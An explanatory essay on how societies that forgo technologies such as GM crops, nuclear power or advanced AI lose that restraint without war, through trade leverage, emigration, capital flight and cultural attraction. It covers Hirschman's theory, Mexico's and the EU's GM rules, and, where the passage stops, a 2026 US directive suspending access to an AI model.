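# How societies that forgo technologies can lose out without war: trade dependence, emigration, capital flight and cultural attraction

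## What does it mean to lose restraint without a war?

Technological restraint is a society's lasting decision not to develop or use a technology that it could have. Several countries have given up nuclear power, Mexico forbids its farmers to plant genetically modified (GM) corn, and most Amish households in North America refuse to own a car. A stronger neighbour can end such restraint by invading. Restraint can also end without war because the society comes to depend on richer trading partners who attach conditions, its savings and skilled people go abroad, or its members come to prefer the life they see elsewhere.

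Absorption is the loss of restraint without conquest. A restraining society is any state, region or community that forgoes a technology that others use. An advanced partner is a society that uses that technology and trades or has other contact with the restraining society. Interest in absorption has grown with AI, because a society that declined to use very capable AI might have to live for generations beside others that used it.

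### Total and selective restraint

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas described restraint as a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing a technology, or at least on deploying it. Weavers did without the flying shuttle, a device that carries thread across the loom, for about five thousand years until 1733, but this was not restraint because they had not decided against it. Maas also lists technologies that people foresaw but left alone, including most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered, as well as radiological weapons and nuclear-powered aircraft.

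Maas reads this record as better than a calculation of national interest would predict. It is weaker evidence about absorption, because most of the deliberate refusals concern weapons or state projects, and the lack of a nuclear-powered bomber, for example, gives people no reason to emigrate. Technologies with large economic benefits are a harder test, and the value societies have given up by refusing them varies enormously. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a list of such cases by the research group AI Impacts, estimates that some countries gave up $1 billion to $10 billion a year by resisting nuclear power, which is at most 1 per cent of a trillion-dollar economy. It estimates that geoengineering, or deliberate intervention in the climate, would be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, and that vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers would have been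 worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion in the COVID-19 pandemic. But no country has pulled ahead of the rest by using either, so neither refusal has been tested against a country made richer by the technology.

A total ban rules out making, importing and using a technology, but many real rules cover less. A society can use a technology and decline to produce it. Mexico wrote a ban on growing GM corn into its constitution in March 2025 (Otero Arnaiz, *Mexico Enacts Constitutional Amendment on the Protection of Native Corn*, 2025), yet it buys about $5 billion of American GM corn a year, mostly for livestock feed (Barrera, *After trade dispute, Mexico officially bans the planting of GM corn*, 2025). A society can also build a technology and refuse to sell it. The nuclear-armed members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, keep weapons that they have promised not to pass on.

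A society can also forgo only the dangerous part of a technology. Barnett (2026) sets out such a plan for AI in *The Closing Window*. States would prohibit training runs (the computation that produces a model) above a set amount of computing power, restrict research that would undermine the limit, and let people keep running existing models that are not catastrophically dangerous.

Each choice has a different weakness. A total ban gives up the most income. Using the technology without building it keeps much of the income but leaves the country dependent on foreign suppliers. Forgoing only the dangerous part may give up little at first, but the loss grows. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, so a fixed limit on computing power eventually lets dangerous models through. A government that wants to keep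 blocking them has to keep lowering the limit, and gives up a little more each time.

### Three forms of absorption

The plainest form is that the society drops its rule. Bhutan kept television out until 1999, when its own government legalised it.

A society can also lose restraint when its rule stays in force but its members leave. East Germany restricted markets and travel rather than technology, but the mechanism is the same. So many of its citizens moved to West Germany that in 1961 the government built a wall through Berlin to stop others from leaving.

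The last way to lose restraint is for a partner to dictate terms, and Mexico's corn is again an example. A presidential decree of February 2023 banned GM corn from dough and tortillas and told government agencies to phase it out of other food and animal feed. The United States challenged both measures under its trade agreement with Mexico and Canada, and in December 2024 it won on all seven of its claims. Mexico declared the measures void the following February, according to the US trade representative's statement *United States Welcomes Mexico's Actions Towards Resolving USMCA Biotech Corn Dispute* (2025), which put American corn exports to Mexico at $5.6 billion in 2024. Sources told S&P Global that the repeal might also ease tension over American tariff threats.

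How far this was dictation is debatable. Mexico had signed the agreement itself, and Juan Carlos Anaya, the head of a Mexican farm consultancy, told S&P Global that Mexico had failed to show the panel that GM corn was harmful. But Anaya also said that the repeal allowed Mexico to keep the trade relationship. Mexico also gave way only where American grain exporters stood to lose. Six weeks later it put the planting ban, which cost them nothing, into its constitution. *La Suprema Corte falló a favor del maíz mexicano* (El Imparcial, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in favor of protecting native corn from GM seed while a lawsuit continues.

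A society can lose restraint because its members leave or because it drops its rule. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay on the consequences of very fast AI progress, distinguishes selection, in which the least conscientious actors gain ground, from adjustment, in which conscientious actors lower their standards to keep up. Emigration is closer to selection, since the rule remains law but fewer people live under it. Dropping the rule is closer to adjustment, and it can happen without any fall in population. A study therefore has to track both laws and population to detect both kinds of loss.

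### How an income gap grows

The pressure behind absorption usually begins with an income gap, the ratio of living standards in the advanced partner to those in the restraining society. If the two start equal, and income per head grows each year at rate *a* in the advanced partner and rate *r* in the restraining society, the gap after *t* years is

((1 + *a*) / (1 + *r*))^*t*

Suppose the society that forgoes a technology grows at 2% a year, its partner grows at 10%, and both have an income of 100 in the first year.

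| Years | Restraining society (2%) | Advanced partner (10%) | Income gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 122 | 259 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 149 | 673 | 4.5 |
| 30 | 181 | 1,745 | 9.6 |

After 30 years the ratio is about 9.6 to 1, and it doubles roughly every nine years. People in the restraining society are 81% richer than when they started. They would have little to complain about if they compared themselves only with their parents, but the pressure comes from comparing themselves with people in the other society.

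The result depends heavily on how the technology affects growth. A partner that grew at 3% would be only 1.34 times as rich after 30 years as the society that refused the technology. If a technology made its users 20% richer once but didn't change their growth rate, the gap would stay at 20%. Most technologies that societies have refused are probably of this milder kind.

A society that forgoes advanced AI might fall behind much faster than societies that gave up earlier technologies. China's economy grew at close to 10% a year for about three decades, but it was catching up with technology that others had already invented, and no economy at the technological frontier has matched that. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the prospect of AI making progress ten times faster within half a decade, with comparable effects on economic growth if physical resources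 allow. If two economies started at the same size and one grew at 20% a year while the other grew at 2%, the first would be about 131 times larger after 30 years. The same paper includes the sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas take time to be procured, produced and put into daily use. But growth rates have jumped before. Guive Assadi notes in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that the Industrial Revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%.

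The restraining society also may not stay at 2%. Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* cites research finding that, in most countries, around 90% or more of the productivity growth that comes from technology is due to foreign technology. A society that refused AI but bought medicines and materials invented with AI's help would share in some of its partner's growth. That would narrow the gap but make it more dependent on its partner.

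### Four routes from the gap to absorption

Trade is the first route to open. The advanced partner can make goods that the restraining society cannot, or can make only at many times the cost, so buying them is the easiest way to live well under a ban. The trade also matters more to the poorer society. If two societies have equal populations and one has 9.6 times the income of the other, trade worth 5% of the poorer society's income is worth about 0.5% of the richer one's, so the richer society can set conditions with little to lose.

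If the forgone technology makes a new factory more profitable abroad than at home, savers invest abroad. Wages and tax revenue at home then grow more slowly, which gives the government a reason to relax its rule against the technology. Capital flight is less closely tied to the income gap than the other channels are, because in standard theory a poorer society is short of capital and should attract it. For capital to leave, the technology has to raise returns abroad by enough to outweigh this effect.

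People weigh what they would gain by moving against the fare, learning a new language and leaving family behind. As the income gap grows, the gain grows too, but these obstacles stay much the same. Someone who earns $20,000 at home gains $20,000 a year by moving if incomes in the partner society are twice as high, and $172,000 if they are 9.6 times as high. This assumes that the partner admits migrants and that its wages keep pace with its average income. The second assumption would be in doubt if machines could do most work.

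Cultural attraction can influence people who never emigrate. Films, visitors and letters from relatives show them what the partner's technology does, and a rule their grandparents took for granted starts to feel like a sacrifice. A wide gap gives them more to notice, such as longer lives or shorter working weeks. But people are also drawn to things that income measures poorly, like music or personal freedom. Attraction may therefore begin while the gap is small, and it may not sway people who value what the rule protects.

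### Conquest and military fear

Conquest can look like peaceful absorption. In Assadi's account of how farming spread, it yielded more food per acre than hunting and gathering, so farming populations grew larger and tended to win fights over land. Hunter-gatherers had to migrate, die or take up farming, even though early farmers were worse fed and more diseased. To anyone who did not know about the fighting, the migration and the switch to farming would look like absorption. The test for telling the two apart is whether the society would have kept its way of life if nobody had been able to attack it.

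History seldom shows clearly whether safety from attack is enough by itself to protect a society that forgoes a technology. Assadi points to hunter-gatherers on remote islands, perhaps including the Andamanese in the Indian Ocean, who escaped competition from farmers for as long as farmers could not reach them by ship. But the sea also kept out traders and left the islanders nowhere to emigrate to, so their survival is not clear evidence either way.

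A society may also give up restraint to prevent an attack. Milner and Solstad studied the spread of twenty major technologies, such as railways and telephones, across nearly 160 countries over about two centuries. Countries adopted new technology faster when power was less concentrated in a few states. They argue that stronger rivalry pushes leaders to override the domestic interests that stand to lose from a new technology. They quote Stalin, who said in 1931 that the Soviet Union was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and had to close the distance in ten or "go under".

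If this kind of fear drove much of past adoption, restraint would fail more slowly in a world at peace than it did historically. It is hard to say how much more slowly, because military and economic pressure are difficult to separate. Milner and Solstad treat vulnerability to attack together with vulnerability to coercion, which can take the form of a tariff. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) also combines the two when it summarises an argument by the political scientist Allan Dafoe that economic and military competition constrain what happens on a large scale, even where everyone is free to make uncompetitive choices for a time. Historical events often involve both pressures too. Tokugawa Japan restricted foreign contact for more than two centuries and gave way after American warships arrived in 1853, and the Americans wanted trade, among other things.

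### Restraint after AGI

Imagining a world without military pressures is one way to separate them from the others. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost all human work as well as people or more cheaply. In a peaceful post-AGI order, no society can or will conquer another, but trade, travel and communication continue. Such a peace might rest on weapons that favour the defender, or on an agreement that the strongest powers enforce. Assadi suggests that a strong and stable advantage for defence might allow societies to avoid an "evolutionary future", one that competition produces and almost nobody would have chosen. The four routes give reason to doubt that defence would be enough, since it does not stop people or savings from leaving.

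A society may still want to forgo AI after others have built AGI, even though its restraint would then do little to prevent a catastrophe, which is the usual reason for restraining AI. Competition may lead people to hand one function of society after another to AI, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that this could erode valuable parts of life, whether or not the automation makes people better off in the long run. A community might want to keep governing itself, teaching its own children or doing work that somebody needs. People who doubt that the peace will hold might also want at least one society to remain able to run itself without AI.

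There are also arguments against restraint. Maas notes in the Verfassungsblog essay that most thinkers concerned with the very long term believe people should eventually build advanced AI if they can make it safe, because it could bring wealth and scientific progress and help against other dangers. Restraint would also bind children who never agreed to it. Someone who emigrates for a cure forbidden at home gains from absorption, while neighbours who wanted enough families to stay to keep the village school open lose.

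## How does trade dependence become leverage?

A country that imports something it cannot easily replace gives its supplier a way to hurt it. In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that trade can threaten a country's independence even when both sides enter it freely and both gain. The threat comes from the gains themselves, because the country would lose them if its partner ended the trade. The partner can therefore ask for something in return for continuing.

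Trade dependence can become leverage when it is asymmetric, meaning that an interruption in trade would hurt one side much more than the other. Leverage is the ability to win concessions by threatening that interruption. The less dependent side might demand a lower price, a vote at the United Nations or, from a society that has banned a technology, the repeal of the ban.

### Supply and influence

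Hirschman separated two ways trade makes a state powerful. The supply effect is the strength a country gains directly from imports of oil, metals or food, above all in war. Its government can protect that strength by stockpiling and by buying from neighbours it can rely on. The influence effect is the power a country gains over a trading partner that fears losing the trade. That fear could push a society into dropping its rule against a technology, although a good stockpile would help it hold out.

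In Hirschman's account, a state's influence over a trading partner grows with the partner's total gain from the trade and with how slow and painful it would be for the partner to find other suppliers and customers. It also grows with the strength of the partner's domestic groups that depend on the trade. If losing the trade would ruin a firm, the firm lobbies its own government to stay on good terms with the foreign state, which may never have to make a threat. A state that wants influence should therefore trade with small, poor countries and buy things from them that nobody else would take at the same price.

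His main example was German trade with south-eastern Europe in the 1930s. Germany was short of hard currency, so it paid through clearing accounts. A German importer of Bulgarian tobacco paid marks into an account in Berlin, and Bulgaria could spend those marks only on German goods. Germany often paid more than the world price, which attracted sellers and made it hard for them to return to other customers. According to *L' europe du sud-est dans la politique economique du troisieme reich (1933-1939)* (1991), Hungary, Romania, Yugoslavia and Bulgaria had little choice but to accept because the western powers took little interest in trading with them. By 1938 Germany supplied about 52% of Bulgaria's imports and bought about 59% of its exports, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's trade.

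Hirschman did not think Germany had planned all this. The turn to the south-east began before Hitler took power, when Germany, a debtor with a weak currency, found trading partners in the same position. He concluded that even ordinary trade between big and small countries, or rich and poor ones, can give one power over the other. A restraining society could likewise come to depend on a partner that never set out to control it.

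Later historical research weakens the German case. In *Nazi economic imperialism and the exploitation of the small*, Ritschl (2001) examined archival records of Germany's foreign exchange balances for 1938–40 and found that trade policy by itself had little effect. Part of the region's earlier dependence came from the collapse of its trade with the Soviet Union, and Ritschl's adjusted figures closely resemble the regional pattern of 1913. *Selling Germany in South-Eastern Europe* (2011) traces the institutions behind the trade to the 1920s, when the Leipzig trade fair built a network of business contacts in the region. These findings count against a Nazi master plan, which Hirschman's general argument does not require.

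It is less clear how much political influence Germany gained from the dependence, because its trading partners also faced the threat of its army. Trade was not enough to keep Yugoslavia on Germany's side. Yugoslavia depended heavily on the German market and signed an alliance with Germany in March 1941, but two days later Yugoslav officers overthrew the government that had signed it. Germany invaded the following month.

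### The cost of losing a supplier

Hirschman argued that the harder a trading partner is to replace, the more a country depends on it. But Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026) point out in *Economic Power in International Trade* that he and nearly everyone who followed him measured dependence by the volume of trade and never calculated what losing that trade would cost.

In *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025) derive a short formula for that cost. Suppose a country spends a fixed share *b* of its production costs on one kind of input, such as machinery, and several suppliers make partly interchangeable versions of it. The elasticity of substitution, *s*, measures how easily buyers switch between these versions. If one becomes 1% more expensive relative to the rest, purchases of it fall by about *s*% relative to the rest. The share of spending on the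 input that goes to the supplier making the threat is *w*.

In the standard model of such a market, the effective price of the whole bundle of versions is

*P* = (*a*₁*p*₁^(1−*s*) + *a*₂*p*₂^(1−*s*) + …)^(1/(1−*s*))

where each *p* is a supplier's price and each *a* reflects how useful its version is. A supplier's share of spending equals its own term divided by the whole sum. Losing a supplier with share *w* therefore removes a fraction *w* of the sum and leaves 1 − *w*. If *s* is greater than 1, the effective price rises by a factor of

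(1 / (1 − *w*))^(1/(*s*−1))

The input makes up only a share *b* of total costs, so the damage to the economy is this price rise in logarithms, multiplied by *b*:

log loss of output = *b*/(*s* − 1) × ln(1 / (1 − *w*))

The economists' version also includes a factor for diminishing returns, which does not change the argument. The loss is larger when the input matters more, substitutes are worse and the supplier has a larger market share. Domestic producers count as suppliers too, which is one reason large economies are harder to threaten.

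The table gives the fall in output at three values of *s* for an input that makes up a fifth of costs (*b* = 0.2). *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) sets the elasticity between foreign suppliers at 6 for goods and 1.78 for financial services, and the outer columns use these values.

| Share of supply lost (*w*) | *s* = 6 | *s* = 3 | *s* = 1.78 |
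|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 7% | 16% |
| 85% | 7% | 17% | 39% |
| 95% | 11% | 26% | 54% |
| 99% | 17% | 37% | 69% |

In the middle column, output falls by about 7% if the country loses a supplier of half the input, by 26% if it loses a supplier of 95%, and by 37% at 99%. The losses get steeper because output depends on the supply that remains, dropping by roughly another 7% each time that supply halves. A supplier that grows from 40% to 50% of the market adds less than two percentage points to the loss it can cause, while one that grows from 85% to 95% adds almost nine.

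These figures apply to an economy that has had time to change what it buys. In the first weeks after a cut-off, factories cannot redesign their products around a different part, so *s* is lower and the loss is greater.

### Near-monopoly and diversification

Because of this steepness, a society that wants to protect its rules may be able to remove much of the threat by keeping a small alternative supplier in business, without replacing the dominant one. By the formula, moving a dollar of purchases to a rival reduces the threatened loss ten times as much when the dominant supplier has 95% of the market as when it has 50%.

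In *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026), an essay for the IMF's magazine, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger argue that a country must accept more or less any terms from a supplier with 95% of an input. At 85%, they argue, the country has real options and the supplier's leverage "dissipates rapidly". The table supports the direction of this claim better than its strength. With *s* at 3, a drop in the supplier's share from 95% to 85% reduces the loss from 26% to 17%, and most governments would still consider a 17% fall in output serious. A drop from 99% to 85% has a larger effect, cutting the loss by more than half.

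Clayton and colleagues' main example is Russia. After the sanctions that followed its seizure of Crimea in 2014, Russia developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones. Clayton and colleagues think this helps explain why the much broader financial sanctions of 2022 had a somewhat muted effect. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Russia also kept selling oil and gas to China and India. In their 2025 paper, they use those sales to show that a threat not to buy, which works by lowering the price of the target's exports, does little if other large customers are ready to buy.

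Using 2019 data, Clayton and colleagues estimate that the United States and its allies often supply more than 80% or 90% of the financial services that a country imports. Finance is a small part of most countries' spending, but it gives the American-led group an outsized share of its power because the group has a near-monopoly on services that are hard to replace. China's power comes almost entirely from manufactured goods.

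Diversification has drawbacks too. The dominant supplier is usually dominant because it is cheaper or better, often thanks to economies of scale, and a country that pays for a second source gives up part of that benefit every year. The dominant supplier can also make diversifying harder. In Clayton and colleagues' model, China may gain from selling its exports cheaply because low prices discourage other countries from building their own factories. Germany, as a buyer, paid high prices for Balkan crops, which made it less attractive for Balkan countries to sell elsewhere. *The Fragmentation Paradox* (Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig, 2025) finds that, if war is possible, reducing dependence may lower the concessions a country must make to keep the peace, but may also raise the risk of escalation because each side has less to lose.

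A society that forgoes a technology may have no alternative supplier if only users of that technology can make the goods it needs, as might happen with medicines designed by advanced AI. Its safety would then depend on having several trading partners that use the technology and do not act together.

### Measuring leverage between countries

If asymmetric dependence gives countries leverage, they should behave differently when that dependence changes. In *International Power*, Liu and Yang (2025) looked for this effect in trade and diplomacy between pairs of countries worldwide from 2001 to 2021.

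In their model, countries first place their import orders. A dispute may then break out, and either government can pay a fixed cost to open negotiations and threaten to withhold its exports in one sector. The other can threaten the same in return. Neither carries out its threat, because both do better by bargaining. Instead, the side that would suffer more pays the other to settle. The expected payment depends on the gap between the two countries' import dependence, with more weight on sectors where substitutes are poor. If the gap is too small to justify the cost of negotiating, neither side pays the other.

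The measure of power Liu and Yang derive from this model is close to the supplier-loss formula when *w* is small, because ln(1/(1 − *w*)) is then almost equal to *w*. This approximation is good enough for most trade, but it is much too low when *w* is large. With *b* at 0.2 and *s* at 3, losing a 95% supplier reduces output by about 9% under the approximation and 26% under the full formula. Their measure therefore probably understates power in the cases that worry governments most, such as China's halt to exports of critical minerals to Japan in 2010. Japan bought about 87% of its critical minerals from China, which controlled 97% of world production.

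Liu and Yang tracked diplomacy with a database that scans newspapers for dealings between governments, including visits, appeals and negotiations. When the power gap between two countries widened by one standard deviation, their non-violent engagement rose by 38.4% in the following year, or by 18.8% measured against the median. Causation could run the other way if governments that expect to negotiate adjust their trade first. Liu and Yang therefore also predicted each pair's power gap from what the importer had bought in 1995–99 and from the exporter's later success in world markets, neither of which reflects current diplomacy between the two. The result held under this test and was stronger in sectors with few substitutes, as the theory requires. It nearly disappeared among the 15 countries that were already in the European Union, where common rules limit what members can do to one another.

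Governments also seem to prepare for pressure. After a close election brought a new party to power in one country and its relations with a trading partner cooled, the partner gained trade power over that country, mostly by importing less from it.

All of this is evidence that governments respond to leverage, but it is weaker evidence that leverage works. Liu and Yang counted meetings and appeals but could not observe what would have happened without them, so a rise in engagement might reflect concessions or repeated refusals.

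Bhattathiripad and Veetil simulated a break in trade between each pair of 80 economies, 3,160 pairs in all. They used a table of trade covering 50 industries and let shortages spread through supply chains while prices stayed fixed. In the median pair, one country loses more than four times as much as the other, and the losses are close to balanced in only one pair in seven. Canada and Mexico would each lose about a tenth of their economic activity in a break with the United States, which would lose about 1% or less. A loss that large would have given Mexico reason to take American tariff threats seriously when it repealed its restrictions on GM corn.

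The two studies disagree about the largest economies. Liu and Yang find that China had more trade power over the United States than the reverse throughout 2001–2020. Bhattathiripad and Veetil find the United States stronger than all of its 79 partners, including China. They object that goods in Liu and Yang's model are made from labour alone, so there are no supply chains through which a disruption could spread. The studies also use different measures. Liu and Yang's main measure is based on shares of each country's imports, and China supplies a far larger share of America's imports than America does of China's. Bhattathiripad and Veetil's simulation includes lost sales as well, and compares the damage with the size of the whole economy. A small society facing a much larger partner would be the weaker side on almost any measure.

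### When leverage fails

In *Beyond asymmetry* (1978), Hirschman argued that his book had overlooked how unequal dependence creates forces that counteract it. The weaker country may want its freedom more than the stronger one wants to dominate it. The weaker country can also concentrate its diplomacy on one or two partners, while a great power has to divide its attention among many. Comparing how much economic harm each side can inflict is therefore a poor way to predict how their relationship will develop.

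People will give up a lot of income to keep a rule against a technology if they regard the rule as central to their way of life, while a foreign government may barely have heard of it. This difference helps protect the rule from trade pressure, but not if most citizens find the rule merely inconvenient.

The political scientist R. Harrison Wagner (1988) used bargaining theory in *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* to show that asymmetric dependence does not by itself give the less dependent side any political influence. Suppose that trade is worth $10 billion a year to a society that bans a technology and $1 billion to its partner. If the partner has bargained hard, it has already used its stronger position to get the best prices it can. To get the ban repealed as well, it has to give something back, such as price cuts worth $2 billion. Both sides will agree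 to this only if the partner values the repeal at more than $2 billion and the society values the ban at less than that. Neither condition depends on the ten-to-one difference in dependence.

The argument is valid, but it assumes that the stronger side has already extracted all it can from the economic relationship, which is often untrue. Competing private firms sell at market prices and leave much of the gain with their customers, so a government can later threaten to take that gain away. Wagner makes the converse point in the notes: a large state that sets its tariffs to extract the most it can from trade cannot also use that trade for political influence. Clayton and colleagues include a similar limit in their theory, in which a target will refuse any demand that would hurt it more than the threatened loss.

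Even then, the partner must care about the rule. A ban gives foreign exporters a reason to lobby for pressure only if it costs them substantial sales. Some demands are also easy to meet. China restricted imports of Norwegian salmon for nearly a decade after the Nobel Peace Prize went to the dissident Liu Xiaobo, an example Yang gives in the Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025). Norway could not have taken back the prize, which an independent committee awards, but the two governments restored relations in 2016 after Norway stated that it would not support actions that undermined China's core interests.

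A threat must also be believable. Cutting off a customer hurts the supplier's own firms, so a government might back down. Clayton and colleagues argue that a power with many partners has a reputation to protect, because if it lets one country off, the others will expect the same.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

The European Union restricted GM crops while the countries that supplied most of its animal feed were adopting them. Several of its governments wanted to keep the crops out of fields and shops, but the law favored the exporters, who also had some trade power. If the theory is right, the EU should have relaxed its rules where they hurt foreign exporters or cut off supplies it could not replace, and kept them elsewhere.

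From late 1998 to May 2004, the EU approved no new GM crops. The United States, Canada and Argentina brought a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. In 2006 the WTO panel found that the EU had caused undue delay in handling applications, and that nine bans in six member states were not based on a proper risk assessment. It did not rule on whether GM food was safe, and it left the EU free to require approval before sale.

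Europe gave way on imports and has approved dozens of GM crops for food and feed. The WTO case was only part of the reason, because the first approval came two years before the ruling and followed new European laws on labelling and tracing, which several governments had made a condition of approval. Canada settled in 2009 and Argentina in 2010, in return for regular talks on biotechnology. The United States asked for permission to retaliate in 2008 and then suspended the request. Mexico, a much smaller economy with far more to lose, gave way within about two months of its own defeat over GM corn.

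Europe barely changed its policy on planting GM crops. In 2008 Austria lifted its bans on importing two kinds of GM maize but kept its bans on growing them. A 2015 directive allowed governments to forbid cultivation without proving any risk, and 17 countries and several regions soon used it. Only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize, is still grown commercially in the EU, mostly in Spain. As with Mexico's planting ban, foreign grain exporters had little to lose from these restrictions, although seed companies lost sales.

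Soy explains much of the difference. The EU imports roughly 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soybean meal a year and grows only about a tenth as much. Most of the imports come from Brazil, Argentina and the United States, where more than nine-tenths of the soy is GM, and European pigs and poultry depend on it for protein. None of the three countries needed to threaten to withhold soy, and none could easily have done so alone, because the other two would have gladly sold more. The pressure came from the EU's own rule, since a ban on GM soy would have worked like a sanction Europe imposed on itself, with *w* equal to the share of world supply the ban shut out.

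Feed companies and livestock farmers made sure politicians knew this, much as Hirschman would have predicted. In 2009 European ports turned away cargoes of American soy that contained traces of GM maize not yet approved in the EU. In 2011 the European Commission allowed such traces in feed, up to 0.1%, for crops whose approval was under way. In 2015 it proposed letting each member state ban the use of imported GM food and feed, but the European Parliament rejected the proposal by 577 votes to 75. Members feared it would be unworkable and bring back border checks inside the single market, and farm groups warned of feed shortages.

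Leverage explains less about Europe's recent move to loosen its rules on gene-edited plants. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that plants made by newer methods, such as gene editing, fell under the GM law. The Commission proposed looser rules for these "new genomic techniques" in 2023, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a deal in December 2025, with formal votes to follow in 2026. Under the deal, plants would be exempt from most GM rules if they had only a limited number of changes that could also have arisen in nature or through conventional breeding. Their seed would need a special label, but food made from them would not. Plants with more complex changes would stay under GM law, and governments could still forbid farmers to grow them.

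American officials had complained about European biotechnology rules for years, but the main push came from inside Europe. Seed companies and plant scientists warned that research would move abroad, and the Commission hoped for crops that needed less pesticide and coped better with drought. A ban was also hard to enforce, because inspectors often cannot tell a gene-edited import from a conventional one. Europe was relaxing its rule on gene-edited plants to keep up with competitors, and no supplier was threatening to cut it off. The lighter rules exclude plants edited for herbicide tolerance, the most common trait in the GM soy that Europe imports.

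## How dependent would a society without advanced AI be?

A society that refused advanced AI could still trade with societies that used it. It would be safest if it sold them things they wanted and bought little from them that it could not replace. Both conditions depend on what human work is worth abroad once machines can do it.

### What it could sell

Suppose an hour of human work in a society without advanced AI makes either one chair or one dose of medicine. In a trading partner that has advanced AI, an hour of machine time makes either four chairs or 100 doses.

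| | Chairs per hour | Doses per hour | Doses given up to make a chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraining society (human work) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Advanced partner (machine time) | 4 | 100 | 25 |

The partner is better at making both, but it still gains by buying chairs. For every chair it makes, it gives up 25 doses that the machine could have made instead, while the restraining society gives up only one. If they trade at ten doses per chair, a worker who makes a chair ends up with ten doses instead of one, and the partner saves 15 doses on every chair it buys. A country gains by selling whatever it gives up relatively little to make, even if its partner is better at making everything. The economist David Ricardo set out this principle, called comparative advantage, in 1817.

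A country as a whole can do at least as well with trade as without it, because it can always decline to trade. But comparative advantage does not guarantee that an hour of work will sell for much. A trading partner won't pay more for a chair than it costs to make one by machine. If machine time costs $2 an hour and a machine makes four chairs an hour, that limit is 50 cents. Someone who makes one chair an hour can then earn at most 50 cents an hour by exporting, even if the wood is free. This wage buys a lot of what machines have made cheaper, but little of anything else. An hour's pay would buy 25 doses of medicine at two cents each, while a barrel of oil at $80 would take 160 hours of work. If machine time then fell to 20 cents an hour, the prices of chairs and medicine would both fall tenfold, so an hour's pay would still buy 25 doses, but the barrel would take 1,600 hours.

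The gains from trade can also disappear as the partner improves. Suppose new machines let the partner make 100 chairs an hour, while it can still make only 100 doses an hour. It now gives up one dose for each chair it makes, just as the restraining society does, so neither side gains from trading. The chairmaker is back to getting one dose for an hour's work, and by then the restraining society may have closed its medicine factories.

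Low export earnings would not by themselves make people poor. Teachers, builders and nurses could keep working for one another much as they do now, and a society that could feed, house and heat itself would need few imports. A society that had to import fuel or grain would be much worse off.

### Land, energy and handmade goods

Machines need electricity, metals and space, so AGI could make these more valuable while making labour cheaper. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips draws roughly 130 to 180 megawatts, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). Kenya already uses its geothermal power to attract data centres with foreign partners. A restraining society with rivers to dam or lithium to mine could profit from AI developed elsewhere, and might gain some leverage if few others could supply the same mineral. It would have to decide whether powering AI abroad was consistent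 with refusing it at home.

The income from resources goes to whoever owns them. If a data centre can pay more for land than a farmer, landowners will lease to the data centre and food will cost more. A government could tax resource exports and share out the money, or restrict sales of farmland to foreigners. Countries with few minerals and little spare land would not have this income to share.

Some people will also pay extra for a handmade bowl, a live concert or a holiday with a human guide. As machines make other goods cheaper, things that still take human hours become relatively expensive, which economists call the Baumol effect. A rich partner with the same population as the restraining society and 9.6 times its income per head could spend 2% of its income on them, which would equal 19% of the restraining society's income. A society that banned AI could also guarantee that no machine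 had done the work.

But the partner's own citizens could make bowls and guide tourists too, and many of them might be looking for something to do. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Anton Leicht expects a country that opts out of frontier AI to find some exports, perhaps tourism and artisanal goods. But Leicht expects those exports to buy a shrinking share of the world economy, partly because AI would help others make cheaper products that were almost as good. Such a country could keep getting richer and still lose most of its influence. The essay assumes that AI will transform the economy and argues that middle-sized powers should secure access to it.

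### What it would buy

A society could buy AI services by sending requests over the internet to a model in a foreign data centre. It could not stockpile these services, so it would lose them if the supplier refused its requests. Alternatively, the society could download a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and run the model on its own computers. A foreign government could not switch off that copy, but it could block sales of new chips to the society.

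A society with a complete ban would import only the products of AI, such as medicines and machine parts, which is closer to ordinary trade. It could stockpile a year's supply of many drugs, giving its government time to negotiate or find another seller. But some products can also bring in an AI service, such as a hospital scanner that sends its images abroad for a model to read.

Most countries already rely on foreign AI services, though they never decided against building their own. Their experience is the best evidence so far of what that dependence is like.

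### The June 2026 directive

On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against misuse, was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

Three days later, the US government sent Anthropic a letter. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter ordered the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Legally, this meant Anthropic needed a licence from the Commerce Department to supply either model to a foreign person. Graylin and Rosenwasser noted in Lawfare that the United States had applied export controls to chips before, but never to an AI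 model.

The order still allowed American citizens to use the models, but they lost access too. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so the company switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people. Businesses using the models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time, some in the middle of a task, and Woodward and Rogoyski found that they usually had no contractual remedy. Anthropic's older models kept working.

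The government did not publish the letter, and Tech Policy Press reported that outsiders knew the government's reasoning mostly at second hand. The immediate trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company tested less capable models, including a Chinese one, and found that they could do the same.

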